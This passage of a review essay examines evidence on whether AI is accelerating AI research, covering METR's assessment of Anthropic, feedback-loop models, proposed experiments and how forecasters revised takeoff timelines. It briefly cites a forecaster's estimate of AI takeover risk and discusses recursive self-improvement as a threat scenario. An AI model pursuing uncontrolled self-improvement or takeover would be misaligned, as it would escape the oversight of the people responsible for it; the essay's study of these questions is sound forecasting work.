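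Suppose the pace of AI progress is 90% likely to double if progress will eventually sustain itself and 70% likely if it won't. Seeing it double would raise a sceptic's probability for self-sustaining progress from 20% to 24% and a believer's from 80% to 84%, so they would disagree about as much as before.

Acceleration without new chips or staff would be much stronger evidence. Suppose β is 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the 17-month example. After a year on fixed chips and staff, software improves nearly three times as fast as at the start if the combined feedback is 1.39, but less than half as fast if it is 0.5. Even a crude measurement could detect this sixfold difference. If the faster result were twenty times as likely on the believer's view as on the other, observing it would bring the two sides close to agreement, as in the earlier example.

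Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just to test how much of a speed-up would remain without new chips. Researchers therefore have to estimate it, which takes data on chips, staff and AI use that companies mostly keep private. Waiting for clear evidence also has a drawback, since progress in the example is already almost three times as fast by the time the year's data are in.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

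METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at this question so far. METR sent a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, to the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

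Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace, which is short of a fast takeoff.

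The result depends on which models the analysis includes. The estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added, and Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The jump would have come with Mythos, a new line of Anthropic models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Including every developer's models lowers METR's own estimate to 1.4.

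| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models including internal ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and then a steeper trend | 1.63 after the jump |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

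The distinction between a jump and a steeper trend matters because a jump may have nothing to do with AI doing research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview, the first of these models, might have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case progress could later slow again. Outsiders had no reliable figures to check this, but METR had figures for training compute and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Readers who accept METR's word can rule out one of the main rival explanations.

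A new technique could also explain a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Better methods can therefore speed up progress for a while even if the feedback from AI labour has not strengthened.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Forecasting AI Futures had suggested that Anthropic might instead optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally.

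Combining data from several companies can also show an acceleration that didn't occur at any of them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the leading companies' combined growth rate rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. A trend in the best available models could steepen in the same way when a faster-moving company takes the lead, so data from one company are easier to interpret than data for the whole industry.

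Readers cannot check METR's central conclusion because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

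How far readers should update therefore depends on how reliable they think METR's judgement is. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that its criticism of redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

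### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that share substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. The pace has risen by 0.9 times its old level. AI's contribution would be about 0.7 of that 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure.

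Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same extra factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

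This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because training new models and testing research ideas draw on separate compute budgets. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so the part of the speed-up that came from buying more chips would disappear, even if AI caused the extra spending. A history of Anthropic could still reasonably credit AI with that part. Yearly figures for Anthropic's research compute would show how large it is.

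Other internal measures provide less evidence about the cause. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions. METR also noted that its own research had found people poorly calibrated when answering similar questions.

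*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 can determine what Anthropic must do under its policy, but it doesn't affect whether progress can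 sustain itself.

### What other companies report

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress a month earlier, in October 2026, around the release of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

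Taken at face value, this shows that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly speeding up progress. Writing code may not have been what limited research, or people may still have spent much of their time directing and checking the AI's work.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported. Both statements could be true, because October's finding compares progress with the company's past. If discoveries are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so AI could be contributing a great deal even while the trend stays straight. To estimate that contribution, Google DeepMind would need to know how fast its researchers would have worked without AI.

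Anthropic has also measured the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues cite its report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The capability condition in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. If all the remaining work counts as human, that share fell from 99% to 74% in five months. If it kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would halve about once a year.

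A yearly halving gives capability returns of about 2, above the threshold of 1, when the other inputs are at Tadepalli's baseline values. The figure drops to slightly below 1 if, as in that baseline, better software caused only 46% of the change and larger training runs caused the rest. The baseline itself gave 3.5. None of these numbers is very reliable, because the growth rate comes from two points five months apart. The work AI completes alone also differs from the work it could do, because staff take time to hand over tasks and often share them with AI.

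OpenAI's statement is less informative. Chan and colleagues quote the company as saying that practically all parts of it use AI assistance, including the teams that train and evaluate future models. But nearly everyone would probably use any helpful tool, however strong or weak the combined feedback was. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

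### From the speed-up to the strength of the loop

Cotra infers from the doubled pace how much labour AI must be supplying. AI capabilities improve through better software and larger training runs, and only software progress has sped up. If software normally contributes between half and two-thirds of progress, it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

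Researchers also need chips for experiments, so speeding up software progress takes a larger increase in labour than the speed-up itself. If labour and computing power have equal weights, the increase must be the square of the speed-up, or between 4- and 9-fold. Cotra then allows for the easy discoveries that faster research has already used up, and arrives at very roughly 10-fold. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold.

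The result is sensitive to the weight on labour:

| Weight on labour | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, as in Greenblatt's equation | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.50, as in Cotra's calculation | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.33, from Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI | 8 times | 27 times |

The calculation also works in reverse. If the staff are right about a 12-fold uplift and software progress is two to three times as fast, labour's weight is between 0.28 and 0.44, ignoring the easy discoveries used up since. With c equal to 1, software progress on fixed chips would then accelerate only if r exceeded a threshold between 2.3 and 3.6. For a given speed-up, a larger uplift means that each extra unit of labour achieved less, so it is not necessarily better evidence for an explosion.

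This is why the same record can look like acceleration or like diminishing returns. Anthropic's index is rising faster when plotted against the calendar, but it would look much less impressive plotted against research labour, because perhaps ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. Neither graph is enough on its own, because progress can accelerate despite steeply diminishing returns to labour if better AI supplies new labour fast enough, and the calendar graph does not show whether labour or chips produced the faster progress.

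Cotra's calculation shows that AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain a doubled pace, because discoveries run out faster while the number of human staff still grows at about the old rate. A growing contribution is consistent with a combined feedback of 0.5 as well as one above 1. If Anthropic's software pace had settled at two to three times its old level, the formula for settled growth would put the combined feedback between 0.5 and 0.67. But the pace has been higher for only about a year, so it may still be rising.

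In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks what METR's findings imply for each stage of the loop. The stages correspond roughly to the three terms in the product above.

Davidson is most impressed by the first step, from better AI to more research labour (c), because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour. On the second step, from more labour to more research (1 − α), Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace of research without faster growth in computing power rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. With equal weights, an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 allows research to go at most 1.3 times as fast on the same chips, and 0.45 allows at most 1.8 times. Both values are hard to reconcile with a twofold speed-up, but the value for US factories is compatible with one because it gives a ceiling of 5.7 times.

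Davidson only slightly raises the estimate for the third stage, from more research to better AI (r). Some of the acceleration came from new methods such as reinforcement learning, which suggests that research effort yielded more than expected. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's contribution should raise this estimate further, because the faster progress must then have another explanation.

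Another possible explanation, based on Tadepalli's argument, is that research compute grew faster. If it did, the evidence for all three stages is weaker, and the low ceilings might still be correct. Davidson's inference about the second stage assumes that only labour accelerated. METR's finding on training compute does not show that, so the most useful missing number is again how much computing power Anthropic gave its researchers each year. Chan and colleagues want companies to report this kind of information. They say that estimating r requires knowing how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers.

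### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

Even with complete records, it would be hard to separate the effects of staff, chips and AI tools, because companies tend to add them at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments that deliberately change one thing.

One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. The result would give an estimate of α. If c is 1, it would also give the value that r must exceed for software progress to accelerate on fixed chips:

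| Output with a tenth of the usual computing power | Implied α | r must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 22% | 0.67 | 3.0 |

The first row matches the answer that six AI safety researchers gave in the poll behind the AI 2027 forecast, and the second matches the forecasters' adjusted figure. When r is 1.39, the central value in the 17-month example, the two rows give opposite predictions. An experiment could replace the forecasters' adjustment with a measurement.

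Testing several computing budgets would reveal more than testing one. A researcher with a hundredth of the usual computing power is in much the same position as one of a hundred researchers sharing the usual amount, as would happen in a software intelligence explosion. If each tenfold cut reduces output by the same percentage, the elasticity of substitution is about 1 and there is no ceiling. If the second cut reduces output by a larger percentage than the first, the elasticity is below 1 and extra AI researchers would eventually stop helping. The experiment would have to last long enough for researchers to change their methods, or it would make computing power look more essential than it is.

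Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, past estimates of r remain relevant when hardware is fixed. If the biggest improvements appear only at larger scales, those estimates are too high for fixed hardware, as Forethought suspects. Davidson makes a similar point about METR's findings, since a doubled pace at a company whose training runs keep growing cannot show how fast software would improve if those runs stopped growing.

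A third set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, and see which change saves more computing power. If data account for most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. An r estimated from past progress would then partly measure the supply of good data, which extra AI researchers might not be able to increase.

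How far this lowers r depends on the type of data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models can already generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI systems could produce that kind of data themselves, so needing more of it would lower r less. The experiment should therefore distinguish data that AI can make from data that people or the physical world must supply.

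Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle everything, since researchers may interpret the results with a flawed model. Small experiments also do not establish what happens at the frontier. Testing an algorithm at that scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations other than the leading AI companies can afford.

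## How forecasters revised their views

Forecasters have not had such experiments, but they have seen a lot of new evidence since 2025, and several published forecasts both before and after seeing it. If their forecasts depended only on their priors, the new evidence would hardly have changed them. Forecasters who saw the same data would have reached similar forecasts if the evidence dominated. A forecast may also move by years because a forecaster rebuilt the model, without any new evidence about the world.

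### A five-year delay from a new model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, explains its revisions in unusual detail. With Lifland's central inputs, the AI 2027 timelines model had a superhuman coder arriving in January 2027. The model that replaced it in December 2025 put the same milestone in December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the delay by cause:

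| Change | Delay | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is automated | 2 years | Modelling, including a corrected bug |
| Computing power for experiments added | 1 year | Modelling |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Other inputs re-estimated | 1 year | 0.6 years from time horizons growing more slowly than expected |

Only the 0.6 years clearly comes from new observations. Even if the revised projections count as data, the total is less than a third of the delay. Part of the largest change corrected an assumption the team had not noticed making, that software would improve twice as fast forever if AI doubled the pace of research. Finding that mistake took no new evidence about AI. (The delay is a little over three years if the comparison is with the version of the old model in which time horizons grew at a constant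 exponential rate.)

Lifland's forecast changed less than his model's. He had expected a superhuman coder in 2030. This was later than the old model predicted, because he suspected the model had errors he had not found. After the rebuild, he expected automated coding, a slightly easier milestone, in mid-2032.

The takeoff forecast slowed too, mainly because the team adopted a new method of estimating whether self-improvement can sustain itself.

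New data can also change a forecast substantially when the model stays the same. An earlier takeoff model by Davidson predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and with the newer figures the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### What new data changed in 2026

When the new model came out, Kokotajlo thought benchmark progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. He suspected that progress had been fast since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing once it took most of their training compute. By April, however, he had moved his median date for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,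 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August medians.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About a year and a half earlier than before |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecast combined three ways of predicting when AI will automate coding. One extrapolates time horizons and another extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The team's favourite extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought automated coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a forecast of May 2028.

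All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. But he chose the inputs to each by judgement, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the team may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing them. The choice of inputs could shift the date by more than two years. If today's uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the date would be September 2027, compared with spring 2030 if it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound.

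The biggest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, which implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Under the model used by Lifland and colleagues, the probability of that speed-up had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive on the team. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November everyone on the team expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

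Lifland and colleagues made one of their new forecasts by applying Bayes's rule to a simulation. They kept the model and its input ranges, and discarded every run in which AI had not accelerated progress by about as much as METR's figures imply. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because this requirement ruled out many runs with faster growth.

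This procedure assumes that the equations are right and that the world matches one of the model's less likely scenarios. When a model gives a probability of less than 4% to what happened, it is at least as reasonable to suspect that the equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors and reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but these also depend heavily on recent figures from Anthropic. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the speed-up there, its contribution was at most about 1.4-fold, and the model had less to explain.

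Most of these revisions concern when AI will take over research. The evidence on how fast progress will be afterwards has changed less. In August the team added the time needed to train each new model to its forecast, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Early results from P-Zero Research's test of AI's research taste also led Lifland to make his estimate of how quickly taste improves about a tenth higher. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher, and he did not change it. In this case, new data brought the two forecasters slightly closer together on an input that matters for takeoff.

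Data have also lengthened forecasts. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 because the unusually fast progress they had thought quite plausible for 2025 had not occurred.

### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano was the main advocate of a gradual takeoff in the debates of 2018 and 2021. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 16 November, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

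In 2021 Christiano gave about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his economic test. That forecast was about the pattern of growth whenever powerful AI arrived, while the new one is about a date, so the similar figures do not show that he has kept his view. He may still hold it, though, since even his old example of a gradual takeoff fitted three years of progress into less than one.

Christiano bases his forecast on the path AI companies are now on, which he says has been on his mind especially in recent weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the forecast as a reaction to the METR assessment. Christiano also rejects the common view that AI will take longer because it needs long experience of the outside world. He argues that humans might be unable to compete even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

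Patel changed his forecast but kept most of the argument behind the old one. For a year and a half he had argued that AI is less useful because it learns poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still holds that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. But he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI research is one of the exceptions. Like mathematics, it has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. AI could therefore become good at AI research first, and the resulting methods would improve AI in general. Patel imagines one year bringing as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

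Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot cheat, and in producing data to match. Patel replied with a study he had paid for, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill had said that such a result would make them consider an explosion less likely. Patel drew the opposite conclusion, because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, work that machine-learning researchers do and AI could take over. His reply is stronger for initial training, which the study covered, than for skills such as video editing, where someone may have to collect examples from people at work.

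### Panels that moved less

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the year this would happen if it did. To qualify, an AI had to be commercially available, cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

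The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it coming by 2039 and a median year of 2050. The overall chance by 2039 was therefore roughly 20%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute measured revisions by repeating a question it had asked nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. Answers were on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small changes roughly halved the gap between the two groups. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

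Groups of forecasters can agree on average even when their members disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Panellists who gave similar answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also had different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue.

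The panel has underestimated recent progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems. Murphy and colleagues reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which happened about a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

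This record is a reason to distrust the panel's late dates. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, since a forecaster can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and still be right that a shortage of chips will limit self-improvement.

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI progress would accelerate. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean progress at least three times as fast as before, whatever the cause. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

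METR then asked participants what they would forecast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. This narrowed the gap between the groups, from the experts' odds being almost three times the superforecasters' to about 1.2 times. The experts hardly changed their forecasts, perhaps because they already expected such AI. Better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected those scores by 2027.

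Experts and superforecasters did not converge in this way when METR asked about consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each of four extreme events a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. There were 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few people could have changed these medians considerably.

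### Why the gaps remain

| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot, 2025 | Threefold acceleration for two years, before 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same pilot | The same | 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Year in which most panellists agree that general AI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
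| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, with no slowdown | About one in three |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

Definitions explain part of the spread. The panel's AI has to be on sale, fairly cheap and recognised by a majority of panellists, and each condition could delay the date. Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after critics pointed out that it had presented an expected share of panellists as an ordinary probability. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a panellist who expects governments to step in could give a later date without disagreeing about the technology. But Lifland and colleagues' white-collar AI must match top experts at virtually every mental task,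 which is at least as demanding as the panel's standard of ability. The remaining differences in wording seem unlikely to account for a gap of two decades.

The groups also had different information. The panel answered six months before METR's assessment, and the pilot took place more than a year before it. Some people also know things the public doesn't. Christiano, for example, recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. Mowshowitz doubts that new information explains the latest revisions. He argues that the companies had already described their pace of development, and that many people were belatedly updating. If he is right, some of November's revisions reflect evidence that had been available for months.

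Selection also matters, since people who take a fast takeoff seriously are more likely to spend years modelling it, and METR invited its experts for their experience with AI research or AI forecasting. Forecasting skill does not separate the camps neatly, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Lifland is a superforecaster.

Forecasters also influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview added to his reasons for expecting major changes within months. Treating Christiano's and Häggström's views as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

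Some of these explanations cannot account for the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who led the work on returns to research in computer chess, because both answered the same question in the same month. In their conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo's odds are more than four times Erdil's, compared with sixteen times for the believer and the sceptic in the earlier example. Their central expectations are much further apart, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough for society to need a plan.

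## The critics' argument and its replies

If people as well informed as Kokotajlo and Erdil cannot agree, a critic may suspect that forecasts of fast takeoff are opinions in mathematical form. The full argument for this suspicion combines points from several critics, none of whom states it in exactly these terms:

1. Whether takeoff is fast depends on a few quantities that lie near a threshold.
2. Existing data do not show on which side of the threshold they lie.
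3. Nobody has tested the equations at the growth rates that matter.
4. A forecast of fast takeoff therefore mostly reports its author's priors.
5. It therefore deserves little weight, and people should expect AI to develop as past technologies did.

The first three claims are mostly true. The fourth is true of only some forecasts, and the fifth needs a further premise that critics often don't state.

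### How much depends on the threshold

Two growth rates accounted for more than half of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation, so the critics are right that a few numbers near a threshold determine whether progress can sustain its own acceleration.

Proving that r is below 1 would rule out a self-sustaining explosion, but not a fast takeoff. In Davidson and Houlden's model, an r of 0.8 means that each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the one before. If software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over the research, the next year brings about 2.4 years of AI progress, ignoring the limits on how good software can get. If it becomes sixteen times as fast, the next year brings about 3.6 years. Both speedups are within the range Davidson and Houlden consider plausible.

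Critics also differ in which claims they reject. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He separates this from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. He also accepts that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Predicting several years of progress in one year is a much weaker claim than predicting a machine that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. *Rebooting the singularity* uses a similar distinction to defend the hypothesis. It argues that a weak version is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

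### What the data leave open

Estimates of r for language models fall above or below the threshold of 1 depending on how researchers measure effort, so nobody can yet say whether r exceeds it.

Critics also find fault with newer evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that benchmarks favour tasks with answers a computer can check, and that companies now train their models on such tasks. He cites an experiment that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could write the software for an experiment, but they ignored feedback and kept pursuing ideas that had clearly failed.

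Patel answers a similar objection by noting that methods developed on checkable problems have spread far beyond them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, reports similar weaknesses from his own group's study of AI agents, but leaves them out of his argument because they might soon disappear. The agents' failures matter more for predicting when AI will take over research than for predicting how fast progress would be afterwards.

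If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the lowest estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power are probably wrong, unless the company also gave its researchers extra chips. The gap in the evidence may be temporary, because AI companies already hold some of the missing figures, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report them in a standard form.

### Forecasting from 1750

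Davidson's 2023 report models how AI's help with research, and the money it attracts, would feed back into further progress. The model forecast about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer compares this to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft, computers or nuclear weapons. The reviewer worries that the model makes many specific assumptions about the form of its equations, any of which could be "completely off".

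One of the reviewer's examples shows how large such an error can be. Davidson's model multiplies computing power by software efficiency, so a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power in a huge training run as in a small one. But when researchers compared the transformer with an older design, the savings grew with the size of the run. Matching a transformer took roughly the 1.18th power of the computing power that the transformer used, measured from the point where the two designs were equal. Going from training runs of 10^24 operations, typical when the reviewer wrote, to the 10^36 that the model might require for human-level AI, simple multiplication understates the benefit of the transformer by a factor of:

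(10^12)^0.18 ≈ 150

Three more advances of this kind would make the error several million.

This mistake would make the forecast too slow. The reviewer saw a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and be much faster than Davidson's report predicted, because this type of model cannot represent a sudden new trick that makes AI far more capable. But if the model did apply, the reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than predicted, because the report may have underestimated how much harder the hardest jobs are to automate than the easiest.

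Thorstad gives an example of an equation that failed in the other direction. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time its growth was exponential or faster. A famous 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. That year is nearly over, and demographers expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Doubts about the takeoff equations should therefore make a forecaster less certain, but they don't show whether takeoff will be faster or slower than the equations predict.

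The reviewer suggested starting Davidson's model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, and looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Such tests would catch some errors, but not an equation that fits the slow early years and fails later, as the population model did.

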